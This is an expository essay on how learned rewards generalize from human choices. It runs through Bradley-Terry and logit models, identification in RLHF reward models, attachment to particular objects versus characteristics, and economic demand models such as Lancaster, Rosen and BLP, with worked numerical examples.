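# At What Level of Abstraction Learned Rewards Generalize from Human Choices

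## How one choice supports several different rewards

Reward learning means estimating what people want from what they do, such as which product they buy, which of two answers they mark as better, or how they carry out a task. The result is a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome a number. Developers then train or build an AI system to bring about outcomes with high numbers. Economists estimate much the same kind of rule, called a utility function, from shopping and commuting data.

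A record of choices lists particular things that somebody took or left. To predict anything about a thing that is not on the list, a learner must decide what to assign reward to. It can assign reward to the things themselves, or to their characteristics, which are properties that different things can share, such as quietness or fat content (also called "features" or "attributes"). It can also assign reward to the ends that the characteristics serve, such as sleep, which quietness helps. The level of abstraction of a learned reward is whichever of these the reward is a function of. Two rewards at different levels can both fit every recorded choice and still predict opposite choices in the next case.

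### Two flats and a gap of 2.2

Suppose a person is choosing between two flats. Flat A is beside a park on a quiet street, and flat B is on a noisy street with no park nearby. The person faces this choice many times and picks A nine times in ten.

The tenth time needs some explanation, because someone with fixed utilities and no noise would pick A every time. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, describe the usual remedy, the random utility model. At each choice the person perceives the settled utility of each option plus a random disturbance, and takes whichever total is higher at that moment. If the disturbances are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve from the statistics of extreme values), the probability of picking A works out to

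P(A over B) = exp(u(A)) / [exp(u(A)) + exp(u(B))]

where u(A) and u(B) are the settled utilities. This is the logit model. Taking logarithms of the odds gives a form that is easier to use:

ln [P / (1 − P)] = u(A) − u(B)

So the log-odds of picking one option over another equal the difference in their utilities. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces this formula to a 1928 paper on chess by Ernst Zermelo. It is also called the Bradley-Terry model, after Bradley and Terry, who rediscovered it in 1952.

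The person chooses flat A over flat B nine times in ten, which is odds of 9 to 1. Since ln 9 is about 2.2, these choices imply that A's utility is about 2.2 units higher than B's. They don't determine the absolute values, because utilities of 2.2 for A and 0 for B fit the choices as well as 102.2 and 100. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, make the general point that pairwise comparisons can determine only differences in reward. This particular ambiguity is harmless because adding the same constant to every option's utility changes no prediction, so one can set B's utility to zero.

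The figure of 2.2 depends on the assumed noise. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) assumed that a human judge answers at random 10% of the time, whatever the options. Under that assumption, the person's deliberate choices must favor A by 17 to 1 for A to be chosen nine times in ten overall, and the gap rises to about 2.8. The predictions below stay the same, because they only apply the same gap to a new pair of flats under the same noise.

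### Three readings of the same choices

Now two more flats come on the market. Flat N is beside a park but noisy, and flat M is quiet but not beside a park. An assistant with only the record of the person's choice between A and B must guess whether to book a viewing of N or M.

One reading of the record is that the person is attached to flat A, that very flat, perhaps because a friend used to live there. Another is that the person likes parks. A third is that the person likes quiet. Each can put the whole 2.2 in one place:

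| Reading | A | B | N | M | Chance of A over B | Chance of N over M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment to flat A | 2.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90% | 50% |
| Taste for parks | 2.2 | 0 | 2.2 | 0 | 90% | 90% |
| Taste for quiet | 2.2 | 0 | 0 | 2.2 | 90% | 10% |

All three readings fit the data perfectly. The park and quiet readings give equally strong but opposite predictions about N and M. The 50% in the top row has less support than the other figures, because someone's attachment to A is no evidence about N or M. The 50% comes from giving both unseen flats the same default value.

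Nor are these the only candidates. Write a for attachment to flat A itself, p for the worth of a park and q for the worth of quiet, and let the utility of a flat be the sum of whatever applies to it. The record then imposes one condition:

a + p + q = ln 9

while the prediction for N against M depends on p − q. The data fix a sum and the decision turns on a difference. Setting a to zero and splitting the rest evenly, 1.1 for parks and 1.1 for quiet, gives 50% again, this time because the person wants both things equally. The weights can also take opposite signs. Someone who loves parks (p = 4.4) and finds quiet streets dreary (q = −2.2) would still pick A over B nine times in ten, and would pick N over M about 729 times in 730.

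Watching the person choose between A and B ten thousand more times would sharpen the estimate of 2.2 but would not narrow down the split among a, p and q. Econometricians call this a failure of identification. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018) defines a quantity as identified if unlimited data of the kind at hand, together with the model's assumptions, would determine it uniquely. Here, the gap between A and B is identified, but the taste for parks is not. Park and quiet are confounded features, since every option in the recorded choices has both or neither.

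People seldom notice that one choice can support several rewards, because they interpret choices using background knowledge. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. Observers assume that the student wanted small classes and a liberal arts education, not a name near the start of the alphabet, though both explanations fit the choice. Background knowledge rules out the alphabetical explanation, but it is much less help in telling whether someone chose a flat for the parks or the quiet, since both are sensible things to want.

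### From flats to language models

Companies that make chatbots have this problem on a large scale, because they use the logit model to turn human judgments into a training signal. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT. Hired labelers ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. The researchers then took a language model, removed its last layer and had it output a single number for each response. The result is called a reward model, a network trained to score outputs so that the scores predict which ones people prefer. Training treats the difference between two scores as the log-odds that a labeler prefers one response to the other, and adjusts the network to make the labelers' actual preferences as probable as possible. The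 loss is about 0.1 if the network scores the preferred response 2.2 higher than the other, and about 2.3 if the network scores that response 2.2 lower. Reinforcement learning then trains the chatbot to produce responses that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Zeng and colleagues still present this as the standard pipeline in late 2026. They also cover direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut that drops the separate reward model but keeps the logit formula.

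Responses differ in far more ways than flats do. Liu and colleagues illustrate the data with two models' answers to a question about who the president of South Africa is. One model replied only "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, gave the date of its knowledge and advised checking a recent source. The human judge preferred the longer reply, which was more up to date, more cautious and more polite. We can't tell from a single comparison how much each of these qualities contributed to the choice.

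A reward model represents a prompt and a response as a long list of numbers, which are the characteristics it uses. Liu and colleagues give the list's length as 4,096 for Mistral 7B, a fairly small model, and 12,288 for GPT-3. In the simplest version, the reward is a weighted sum of these numbers, and learning it amounts to a logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' numbers. If a weight, or a combination of weights, makes no difference to any comparison in the data, it stays undetermined, as p − q did for the flats.

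Training still has to produce some prediction. Wojtowicz and colleagues observe that the standard Bradley–Terry model treats every difference between the options as an equally plausible cause of the choice. In the example of the flats, if park and quiet are entered on the same scale, with a mild penalty on large weights, the model would credit them equally and predict a 50% chance of choosing N over M. That prediction is a reasonable hedge when you don't know which feature mattered, but it is wrong for a person who cares only about quiet, and more choices of A over B would not correct it.

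Checks on held-out data can miss this kind of error. Ouyang and colleagues divided their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and tested on the fifth. The models predicted the preferences of the new labelers 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for labelers they had trained on. This is a good result, since the labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. But the new labelers were comparing the same sort of responses. If accuracy and length went together in the training pairs, they presumably did in the test pairs too, so a model that had learned to reward length would have passed.

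The error shows when the features no longer occur together. A case is out of distribution when it is unlike the cases from which the model learned. Flats N and M are out of distribution in a way that is easy to miss, because the earlier examples included both parks and quiet, but not in these combinations. The *Deep Value Benchmark* (2025) sets up this situation for language models by pairing a deep value with a surface feature in the examples and then separating them.

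### The value generalization problem

Also observing the person choose between N and B, or between N and M, would help separate the weights. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025) raises a broader worry, which remains even when a learner has read every available choice correctly. He calls it the value generalization problem, and it arises because people care about far more outcomes than their behavior can ever show. For example, de Font-Reaulx values not having a scorpion in the bedroom but has never had to make a choice that shows this.

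Let V be the person's values, a function that assigns a number to every outcome the person cares about. The number represents how the person would judge the outcome on encountering it, so V covers outcomes the person has never thought of. Let S be the part of V that the person communicates through behavior, and let V′ be the values that the AI system attributes to the person. Then V′ can agree with V everywhere on S and still assign any number to each outcome outside S.

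De Font-Reaulx distinguishes the value generalization problem from the older problem of underdetermination, in which the same behavior fits several values. For example, if a man called Ben takes a can of anchovies off a shelf, he may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the can. Knowing that Ben hates anchovies largely resolves this ambiguity. The value generalization problem remains even once we know that Ben wants tuna, because we can infer little from that about what else he cares about.

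Whether the flats example is a problem of generalization or underdetermination depends on the level of abstraction. If values belong to outcomes, as in de Font-Reaulx's notation, the learner has the values of A and B right and lacks only those of N and M, so the problem is generalization. If values belong to characteristics, the learner has failed to work out what the person was choosing, so the problem is underdetermination.

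How bad the problem is depends on how orderly human values are. If people valued things strictly in proportion to the pleasure they bring, a learner could predict the rest of their values from a small sample. But the values people actually report, such as fast cars, freedom of speech and the survival of the tiger, do not seem to follow such a simple rule. Statistical methods can still work in narrow domains, and de Font-Reaulx grants that Spotify predicts quite well whether a listener will like an unfamiliar band. Spotify can use data from millions of other listeners, whereas a new technology or a new kind of catastrophe has no earlier cases to correlate with.

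The problem also grows with the system's power. Software that can only choose the next song needs to be right about songs, but a system that can bring about a much wider range of outcomes needs to be right about all of them, including remote ones that behavior has never had any bearing on. De Font-Reaulx is still optimistic, arguing that a learner can infer unseen values from the ends they serve. The scorpion example supports some optimism, since almost anyone would guess right about a total stranger. But that case is easy, whereas a friend who knew only that the person prefers A to B would have to ask about N and M.

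There are four main views on what a learner should infer from a choice. The first is that people value particular things, so a choice of A is evidence about A and little else. The second is that people value the characteristics of things, and the third is that they value the ends those characteristics serve. The fourth is that the system should learn the level of abstraction along with the reward. Proponents disagree about whether choices alone can identify the level, how well characteristics predict what people choose, which level trained models learn from preference data, and how much harm results when a system optimizes a reward learned at the wrong level.

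## The case that people value particular things

Economists often start from a goods model, in which people have preferences over the objects themselves. A basket is described by the quantity of each good in it, and a utility function assigns each basket a number. The model needs no description of what the goods are like. *Goods versus characteristics* (Polisson, 2012) uses British milk purchases to compare this model with the characteristics model, in which a basket's utility depends only on how much of each characteristic it contains.

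The goods model is the more general of the two. Any utility over characteristics implies a utility over the goods that carry them, so the goods model can represent every taste that a characteristics model can. It can also represent tastes that a given characteristics model can't. Take the prices and quantities from one of Polisson's examples, and suppose they belong to three drinks that we describe only by their protein and calcium:

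| Drink | Price | Protein | Calcium |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Y | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Z | 6 | 2 | 1 |

A shopper with 84 to spend puts half into X and half into Z, and gets 20 units of protein and 19 of calcium. Spending the same money on Y would have bought 21 units of each. Someone who wanted only more protein and calcium would never buy the mixture. Under a characteristics model, we can explain the purchase only by adding another characteristic, such as taste, or by treating it as a mistake. Under the goods model, we can explain it by the shopper's liking for X and Z.

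This generality appeals to developers of reward learners because a hand-written list of features may omit the one that mattered. If a person chose flat A for its morning light and the list contains only parks and quiet, the learner will attribute the light's appeal to parks or quiet and carry the error over to the next flat. An object-level learner doesn't need a list. But its good fit to past choices is only weak evidence for it because, as Polisson points out, a general model is always at least as likely as a special case of it to be consistent with the data.

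A "good" in this model is usually a kind of thing, such as whole milk, and any pint is as good as another. An economist could rank each pint separately, but for milk that would be pointless. The stronger claim, that people value individual things, rests on cases where they refuse a replacement that is as good or better.

### Keeping a valuable thing when a better one is on offer

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen thought that such refusals can be reasonable. *Rescuing conservatism* (Cohen, 2011) defends a bias toward keeping what is valuable even when something of greater value could replace it. The argument relies on two ways of valuing a thing that go beyond the amount of value in it. A person can value something as the particular valuable thing it is, such as an old library, or for its special relation to them, such as a grandmother's ring. Cohen adds, more briefly, that people must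 accept some things as given and not treat everything as material for improvement.

Suppose a town's old library has a value of 10, and the council could replace it with one that has a value of 11. A council that maximizes value would rebuild, but a conservative in Cohen's sense would keep the old library, even though this leaves the town with slightly less value.

To represent this bias, a reward function has to change its ranking of the two buildings once one of them exists. Raising the old library's score to 12 wouldn't work, because the council would then also choose the old design for an empty site, where there is nothing to conserve and it should choose the better design. The ranking can change only if the function's outcomes include some history, so that "a new library on an empty site" and "a new library where the council destroyed the old one" get different numbers. *Value Conservatism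 and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, a 2021 article in the journal *Utilitas*, describes the same asymmetry as an intuition that we have stronger reason to preserve some sources of value than to promote them.

It is unclear how strong the bias should be. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the book that contains Cohen's essay, the bias is not absolute, so a large enough improvement can outweigh it. In *The Truth in Conservatism*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, Harry (2007) quotes Cohen declining to say how much weight the bias should have against other considerations. A learner would have to estimate that weight from what people do, even if Cohen's critics are right that attachment merely distorts our preferences, because people who refuse the better library still want the old one.

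### Why not trade up?

Philosophers of love call their version of this puzzle the fungibility problem. A thing is fungible if an equally good one can replace it without loss, as one banknote can replace another. Suppose Ann loves Tom because he is witty and kind. Then she apparently has more reason to love someone wittier and kinder, and should replace Tom with that person. An exact double of Tom should also be just as good as Tom. Hardly anyone who loves another person accepts either conclusion.

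Niko Kolodny's *Love as Valuing a Relationship* (2003) answers that Ann's reason for loving Tom is their relationship, which includes the history they share. Neither the wittier stranger nor a double who appeared this morning has that history with her. In *Irreplaceability and Unique Value* (2004), Christopher Grau argues that people can value an irreplaceable thing for its own sake even though its value depends on facts outside its intrinsic makeup, such as its past. On this account, Tom's wit can explain why Ann first went to dinner with him without making him replaceable now.

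This is a problem for a system that learns from Ann's choices. In the first month, a reward for wit and kindness might predict her choices very well. Ten years later, a system using the same reward would recommend a stranger, even though the early record contained no errors.

### Experiments with perfect copies

The claim that people value particular things can be tested, though the examples of love and old libraries rely on intuition. The utility of flat A is a + p + q, where a is the person's attachment to the flat itself, p is the worth of the park, and q is the worth of the quiet. An exact double of A, with the same park and the same quiet, has utility p + q, so the log-odds of choosing A over its double equal a. Someone who picks each half the time has no attachment to A, while someone who picks A nine times in ten has an attachment worth 2.2, which would account for the entire original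 preference for A over B.

Psychologists have run comparisons of this kind with toys and paintings. In *Children prefer certain individuals over perfect duplicates*, Hood and Bloom (2008) showed children a machine that appeared to copy any object, though an accomplice behind a screen supplied the matching item. The children were less willing to accept a copy of an attachment object, such as the toy they slept with, than a copy of a favorite toy. The University of Bristol's announcement of the study, *Why children love their security blankets*, gives the ages as three to six. A quarter of the children refused to let the machine copy their attachment object, and most of those who agreed wanted the original back.

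A second study makes it less likely that the children simply distrusted the machine. The researchers put a metal goblet in the machine and told six-year-olds either that it was special because it was made of precious metal or that it had once belonged to the Queen. Children valued a copy of the silver goblet as much as the original, but they often valued the Queen's goblet above its copy. Distrust of the machine should have lowered the value of both copies.

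Gelman and Davidson (2016), in *Young children's preference for unique owned objects*, asked 36 three-year-olds to choose between an old, visibly used toy and a new, more attractive one of the same type. The children preferred the old toy only when it was their own, and they didn't expect the researcher to share that preference. So the data from other people that helps Spotify is of limited use here, because it can show that children get attached to blankets but not which blanket a particular child wants.

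Adults make similar distinctions about art. *Art and authenticity* (Newman and Bloom, 2012) reports five experiments on why people value originals above duplicates. *The psychology behind the appeal of original artwork* (Jarrett, 2012) describes one in which 180 people estimated the value of two paintings of the same covered bridge. Half read that two artists had happened to paint the same scene, and they gave the paintings similar values. The rest read that one artist had copied the other, and they gave the copy an especially low value and the first painting an especially high one. Both groups saw the same two pictures, so the difference came from the story about how they were made.

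In the final experiment, 256 people read about a bronze sculpture or a piece of furniture. Hearing that the maker had worked by hand rather than with machinery greatly raised the value people put on the sculpture but made far less difference for the furniture. Newman (2013), in *The duality of art*, interprets such results as reflecting a belief in contagion, the idea that an object acquires a special quality through physical contact with a person.

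These accounts give the direction of the effects but not their size. For size, the best evidence comes from Gjersoe, Newman and colleagues (2014), in *Individualism and the Extended-Self*. They asked 241 adults in the United States and India to imagine that physicists had built a machine that makes exact copies. Each person saw one object and its duplicate, and rated both on market value, on how much they would like to own it and on whether it belonged in a museum. The averages, on a scale from 0 to 100, were:

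| Object | US, original | US, duplicate | India, original | India, duplicate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painting by a famous artist | 75.8 | 38.5 | 69.9 | 57.0 |
| John F. Kennedy's sweater | 78.5 | 28.6 | 59.9 | 49.1 |
| Dinosaur bone | 83.6 | 43.9 | 73.0 | 45.0 |
| Moon rock | 79.8 | 49.0 | 76.0 | 44.0 |

Respondents favored the original in every comparison, although the gap for the sweater among Indian respondents was small enough to be chance. A repeat with 609 people replaced Kennedy with each person's favorite living celebrity, and Indian respondents then clearly preferred the original sweater too. The gap for paintings and sweaters was still larger among Americans.

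The copied painting still kept about half of the original's rating among Americans and about four-fifths among Indians. These proportions are rough because they come from an average of three different questions, but they fit neither a reward that depends only on the particular object nor one that depends only on properties a copy would share. In the notation of the flats, both a and p + q are well above zero.

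Liao, Meskin and Fletcher (2020) warn in *The Vanity of Small Differences* that someone who puts a high price on an original artwork may only be estimating what other people would pay, rather than showing how much they value it themselves. They therefore asked 286 visitors to an exhibition in Leeds about artistic quality instead of price. The exhibition showed six tapestries that Grayson Perry had designed on a computer and a Belgian firm had woven by machine. Visitors who agreed more strongly that the tapestries held Perry's "true essence" also rated them higher, by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale for each extra point of agreement. Thinking the tapestries unique made no detectable difference to the ratings. This is a correlation, so visitors who already liked a tapestry may have been readier to see the artist in it.

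The effect also depends on what the object is for. Hyperallergic's *Why Artworks Are Like People* describes a small study by Newman, Daniel Bartels and Rosanna Smith, in which 37 undergraduates read about a student whose artwork or tool was duplicated and then destroyed. They accepted the duplicate as a continuation of the original more readily when it was a tool than when it was an artwork. The artists' organization a-n quotes Newman's prediction that an object's history matters less as its usefulness matters more. If he is right, the object-level view is strongest for keepsakes, artworks and loved ones, and weakest for most of what people buy.

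### Is identity just another feature?

A critic can accept all these results and still deny that people value objects as such. "Being this very blanket" is a property of the blanket, and "having belonged to the Queen" is a property of the goblet. A characteristics model that includes such properties will fit the children's choices perfectly. The *Utilitas* article *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* similarly argues that consequentialists can count historical significance as a source of value in its own right, and so explain many of the cases that Cohen used against them.

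Even if every attachment can become a feature, the dispute is not merely verbal, because identity features and ordinary features lead to different predictions. "Being flat A" applies only to flat A. Learning its worth therefore changes no prediction about other flats, whereas learning the worth of parks changes the prediction for every park-side flat that later comes on the market. A model whose only features are identities is a goods model. Economists who estimate demand from characteristics often add a separate term for each product, which raises the same issue.

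The two kinds of feature also require different actions. A system can satisfy a taste for parks by finding or building another flat beside a park, but it can satisfy an attachment to flat A only by looking after flat A.

History is a less clear-cut case than identity. The Queen owned many things, so a learner that sees a child prize one royal goblet can reasonably predict interest in another. To that extent the critic is right, and some of what looks like attachment to a particular thing does generalize. But a copy doesn't share the original's history. Bruce Hood, writing in Boston Review, gives the example of a polystyrene cup that becomes irreplaceable if it turns out to be the last one Elvis Presley drank from. A factory can make a physically identical cup, but Presley won't have drunk from it.

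Identity features also pose a practical difficulty, because every object has an identity. The Creativity Post's *The Value of Authenticity and Irreplaceability* argues that all things resist replacement in some sense, and that this alone may not be significant. A pint of milk has an identity just as a child's blanket does. A learner that allows for attachment must still find out which objects people are attached to, and they aren't attached to most objects.

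### What to predict about something new

The main objection to an object-level reward is that it gives no guidance about new objects. A learner could know exactly how much a person values each of a thousand flats and still have no basis for ranking two more. De Font-Reaulx's worry about values that behavior never reveals then applies to every new object, even an ordinary one.

A defender can reply that a learner should give no guidance when the evidence supports none. Suppose the person in the flats example cares only about quiet and would choose M over N nine times in ten. A learner that has wrongly settled on parks predicts N with 90% confidence. Under the usual logarithmic penalty, its average loss is about 2.08, compared with 0.69 for a learner that assigns each flat 50% and 0.33 for one that has settled on quiet. Committing to one feature therefore beats assigning 50% only if the chance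 of having picked the right feature is above about 79%. If the only evidence is choices of A over B, that chance is far below 79%, and an assistant would do better to ask the person.

The reply works only if the system treats a missing value as unknown. If it gives every new flat a default score of zero while A has 2.2, it will recommend A over all of them despite having no evidence about them. Cohen's argument does not justify this, because it supports keeping things that people have reason to value, and ignorance about the alternatives is not such a reason.

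A learner can also use features without committing to one. If other evidence makes it 70% likely that the person cares about quiet and 30% likely that they care about parks, the learner can predict M with 66% confidence, which is more accurate on average than predicting 50%. An object-level learner ignores that evidence. This is tolerable for an assistant that looks after a few treasured possessions and can ask about the rest. It is much worse for a chatbot, which rarely writes the same long response twice, so a reward attached to individual responses would give almost no guidance on what to write next.

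## The case that people value characteristics

A reward attached to characteristics also applies to things nobody has chosen yet, because a new thing is usually a new mixture of familiar properties. The economist Kelvin Lancaster proposed a similar theory of shopping in 1966. *A New Approach to Consumer Theory* (Lancaster, 1976) restates its two assumptions, that goods have characteristics in fixed proportions and that shoppers have preferences only over those characteristics.

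### A drink that nobody has sold yet

Let q be the list of quantities a shopper buys, and let A be a table with one row per good and one column per characteristic. The shopper's total amount of each characteristic is then

z = A′q

The prime means that the table's rows and columns are swapped, so the multiplication gives the total protein in all the drinks, then the total calcium. Utility depends only on z. For the drinks X, Y and Z in the earlier example, the rows of A are (1, 2), (1, 1) and (2, 1), with protein first. Fourteen bottles of Z cost 84 and give z = (28, 14).

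Suppose one shopper values each unit of protein at 2 and each unit of calcium at 1. With 84 to spend, this shopper does best with those 14 bottles of Z, worth 70. A second shopper values protein at 1 and calcium at 2, and does best with 21 bottles of Y, worth 63. A dairy then launches drink W, which costs 7 and contains 3 units of protein and 1 of calcium. The same 84 buys 12 bottles, with 36 units of protein and 12 of calcium. They are worth 84 to the first shopper, who should switch, and 60 to the second, who should stay with Y.

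The prediction required adding one row to A, but no new tastes. The characteristics model also has far fewer numbers to estimate than a goods model. Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes (1995), in *Automobile Prices in Market Equilibrium*, point out that with 100 products, it takes 10,000 numbers to describe how each product's price affects the sales of every product. If people care about five characteristics, the number of tastes to estimate depends on those five and not on the number of products.

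Lancaster's model achieves this economy by assuming that people value an exact copy as much as the original. In the notation of the flats example, it sets a, the attachment to flat A itself, to zero. The experiments with duplicated paintings and blankets show that this assumption is wrong for some objects, though it causes little error for milk.

### Reading tastes from prices

A shopper can mix drinks to get almost any balance of protein and calcium, but can't combine cars or flats in the same way. As Rosen (1974) notes in *Hedonic Prices and Implicit Markets*, two six-foot cars are not equivalent to one twelve-foot car, because you can't drive both at once. A buyer has to choose one package of characteristics from those on sale, and its price need not rise in proportion to the amount of each characteristic.

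Rosen starts from the hedonic price function p(z), the lowest price at which the market offers a package with characteristics z. If two sellers offer the same package at different prices, buyers consider only the cheaper offer, whoever is selling it. A buyer with income y who chooses z has y − p(z) left for everything else, and picks the z that maximizes utility U(y − p(z), z).

Consider a slightly quieter flat. It brings some extra utility directly, and it takes away some money that would have bought other things. If the gain outweighs the loss, the buyer should go quieter still, and if the loss is greater, the buyer has gone too far. At the best package the two balance, which gives

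∂p/∂zᵢ = (∂U/∂zᵢ) / (∂U/∂x)

where x is money left for other things. The left side is the slope of the price in characteristic i. The right side is the buyer's marginal willingness to pay, meaning the money the buyer would give up for a little more of that characteristic.

Suppose quietness runs from 0 to 10 and monthly rent in dollars is 600 + 5z². A buyer who values each point of quiet at $60 compares the following flats:

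| Quietness | Worth to the buyer | Rent | Worth minus rent | Slope of rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 300 | 725 | −425 | 50 |
| 6 | 360 | 780 | −420 | 60 |
| 7 | 420 | 845 | −425 | 70 |

The buyer takes the flat rated 6 for quiet, where one more point costs $60 at the margin. Someone who values a point at $40 takes the flat rated 4, where the marginal cost is $40. So an analyst who knows the rent curve and which flat each person took can work out how much each of them valued a point of quiet.

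In practice, the analyst has to estimate the curve. In Rosen's first stage, the analyst regresses the prices of many products on their characteristics, using whatever functional form fits best, then calculates the slope at the package each buyer chose. The method requires that everyone perceive the same amount of each characteristic in a given product, and that there be enough products for buyers to adjust their choice finely. It gives each buyer's willingness to pay only at the chosen package, so hedonic prices do not reveal whole preferences.

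### Reading tastes from choices

Many decisions have no useful price attached, and many menus are short. For these, economists use a discrete choice model, which gives the probability that a person picks each option. Berry and colleagues credit much of the method to Daniel McFadden's work of the 1970s. His conditional logit keeps the logit formula but replaces each option's utility with a weighted sum of its characteristics:

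P(j) = exp(w·xⱼ) / Σₖ exp(w·xₖ)

Here xⱼ lists the characteristics of option j, w lists their weights, and the sum runs over every option on the menu. The analyst looks for the weights that make the recorded choices most probable.

Suppose the person who picks flat A over flat B nine times in ten also picks N, the noisy flat beside a park, over B three times in four. N and B differ only in the park, so the park's weight is ln 3, about 1.1. With a set to zero, the weight on quiet is ln 9 − ln 3, also about 1.1. If we add rent as another characteristic and an extra $100 a month lowers utility by 0.5, the park is worth about $220 a month.

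Transport planners were early users of these models and still rely on them. Hawkins and Armantalab (2026) report in *Why Do We Need Travel Behavior Theory in the Age of AI?* that Lancaster's theory underlies much travel research and that random utility remains the field's dominant assumption.

### The red bus and the blue bus

A standard example from transport shows how the conditional logit can go wrong. A commuter drives half the time and takes a red bus the other half, so the model gives the car and the bus equal utility. The bus company then paints half of its buses blue. If the commuter doesn't care about color, driving should stay at 50% and each color of bus should get 25%. But the model now has three options of equal utility and gives each a third, so it predicts that driving will fall from 50% to 33%.

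The model also implies that the paint made the commuter better off. With logit noise, the average utility of the best option on a menu is, up to a constant,

ln Σₖ exp(uₖ)

The repainting raised this figure from ln 2, or 0.69, to ln 3, or 1.10. The gain of 0.41 is more than a third of what the park was worth to the flat hunter. With 99 colors of bus, the figure would reach 4.6, and adding more colors would raise it without limit.

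The problem comes from the noise, not from the weights on characteristics, which give the two buses the same score because their characteristics are the same. The logit draws a separate random disturbance for each option, so every new color gives the commuter another chance of a high draw. As a result, the odds of choosing the car over the red bus stay the same whatever other options are available, a property called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Berry and colleagues trace criticism of this property to Gérard Debreu in 1960.

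They also show how the problem distorts the analysis of car markets. Suppose that the very cheap Yugo and a Mercedes have equal market shares. If buyers differ only in their independent disturbances, a rise in the price of a BMW must send equal numbers of buyers to each. One would expect people who had planned to buy a BMW to consider the Mercedes rather than the Yugo.

### Letting product tastes back in

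Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes deal with this by letting people put different weights on the same characteristics. Economists call the result the BLP model. In the simplified form that Berry and Pakes (2007) use in *The Pure Characteristics Demand Model*, with the random disturbance added back, person i's utility from car j is

uᵢⱼ = xⱼ·βᵢ − αᵢpⱼ + ξⱼ + εᵢⱼ

The first term multiplies the car's measured characteristics, such as its size and fuel efficiency, by the person's own weights βᵢ. Each weight is the population's average plus a personal deviation. Someone with a high weight on size gets high utility from every large car, and so tends to replace one large car with another. This is what sends the BMW buyers to Mercedes. The second term is the price, pⱼ, multiplied by how much a dollar matters to that person. (In the 1995 version, price enters through the income a household has left for other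 things.)

The third term, ξⱼ, is the car's unobserved quality, which includes things buyers know about that aren't in the data, such as style, prestige and reputation. It is the same for every buyer. Carmakers also know about it and charge more when it is higher. An analyst who leaves it out will see people paying more for prestigious cars and conclude that they hardly mind high prices. To avoid this, Berry and colleagues use the characteristics of rival cars, which affect a car's price because a car with close rivals can't carry a large markup. They assume that these characteristics are unrelated to ξⱼ.

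The last term, εᵢⱼ, is a separate random draw for each pairing of a person with a car. The same kind of term caused the problem with the buses. Varying the weights reduces the problem but doesn't remove the term.

Berry and colleagues estimated all this for nearly every car model sold in the United States over twenty years, mostly from total sales. The procedure starts with a guess about how widely tastes vary and simulates a population of buyers. It then adjusts every ξⱼ until the simulated market shares equal the real ones. If the resulting qualities are correlated with the rival cars' characteristics, the guess was wrong, and the procedure tries another.

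When everyone has the same weights, a simple formula gives the adjustment, ξⱼ. The average utility of a car, relative to buying none, is the logarithm of the share of households that buy it minus the logarithm of the share that buy no car. If 2% of households buy a certain car and 90% buy none, its average utility is ln(0.02/0.90), or about −3.8. If its measured characteristics and price account for −4.5, then ξⱼ is the difference, about 0.7.

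So ξⱼ is whatever number makes the model's predicted sales of the car match its actual sales. Like a value in a goods model, it belongs to one product. This weakens Lancaster's promise about new goods, because an analyst can take a planned car's size and fuel efficiency from the blueprints but has to guess its ξⱼ. The person-by-product term is even more specific, since it gives each person a separate taste for each product.

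### What happens without tastes for products

Berry and Pakes describe models that contain the term εᵢⱼ as having "tastes for products". Their alternative, the pure characteristics model, removes only that term. Two products with the same characteristics, including unobserved quality, then give a person the same utility, so a second bus that differs only in color gives them no more utility than the first.

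The two models' predictions diverge as more products enter a market. In the model with tastes for products, some people will always prefer a new product for no reason the model gives, so sellers can keep prices above cost however many near-copies there are, and each buyer's utility grows without limit. In the pure model, a new product benefits a buyer only to the extent that its characteristics differ from those of products already on sale. The gains from further products shrink toward zero, and competition drives prices toward cost.

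Berry and Pakes simulated a market with about 100 products a year for three years, in which buyers cared only about characteristics. They then fitted both models to the sales. For the five cheapest products in the first year, a 1% price rise would cut sales by the following percentages:

| Market share | True fall | Pure characteristics model | Tastes for products | Tastes for products, then ε removed |
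|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.21% | 11.0 | 14.6 | 1.8 | 14.6 |
| 4.02% | 26.8 | 24.5 | 2.3 | 24.7 |
| 0.11% | 30.8 | 46.3 | 2.9 | 45.3 |
| 0.004% | 100.0 | 100.0 | 3.7 | 100.0 |
| 0.89% | 63.4 | 58.5 | 4.9 | 57.9 |

The model with tastes for products made poor predictions because many of its buyers had a private liking for a product and kept buying it when its price rose, when in fact they could find something nearly identical. For the last column, Berry and Pakes kept that model's estimates of how much tastes for characteristics vary, removed ε and recalculated the rest. The predictions became about as good as those of the pure model. So a learner can get the variation in people's tastes roughly right and still predict their behavior badly because of its assumptions about the noise.

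Surprisingly, the same error had little effect on the estimate of how much buyers gained from three years of new products and falling prices. The true gain was $266 per person, and the model with tastes for products estimated $259. It gave buyers a bonus for each additional product, but to match the small market shares it also had to set the products' average quality far too low, and the two errors roughly canceled.

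These figures come from one simulated data set in which the pure characteristics model was true by construction. They show the error that comes from assuming product tastes that buyers don't have. If real buyers do have such tastes, the pure model will make the opposite mistake and predict that they give up a favorite product over a price difference of a few cents. It is also slow to compute, and it can predict zero sales for a product that did sell.

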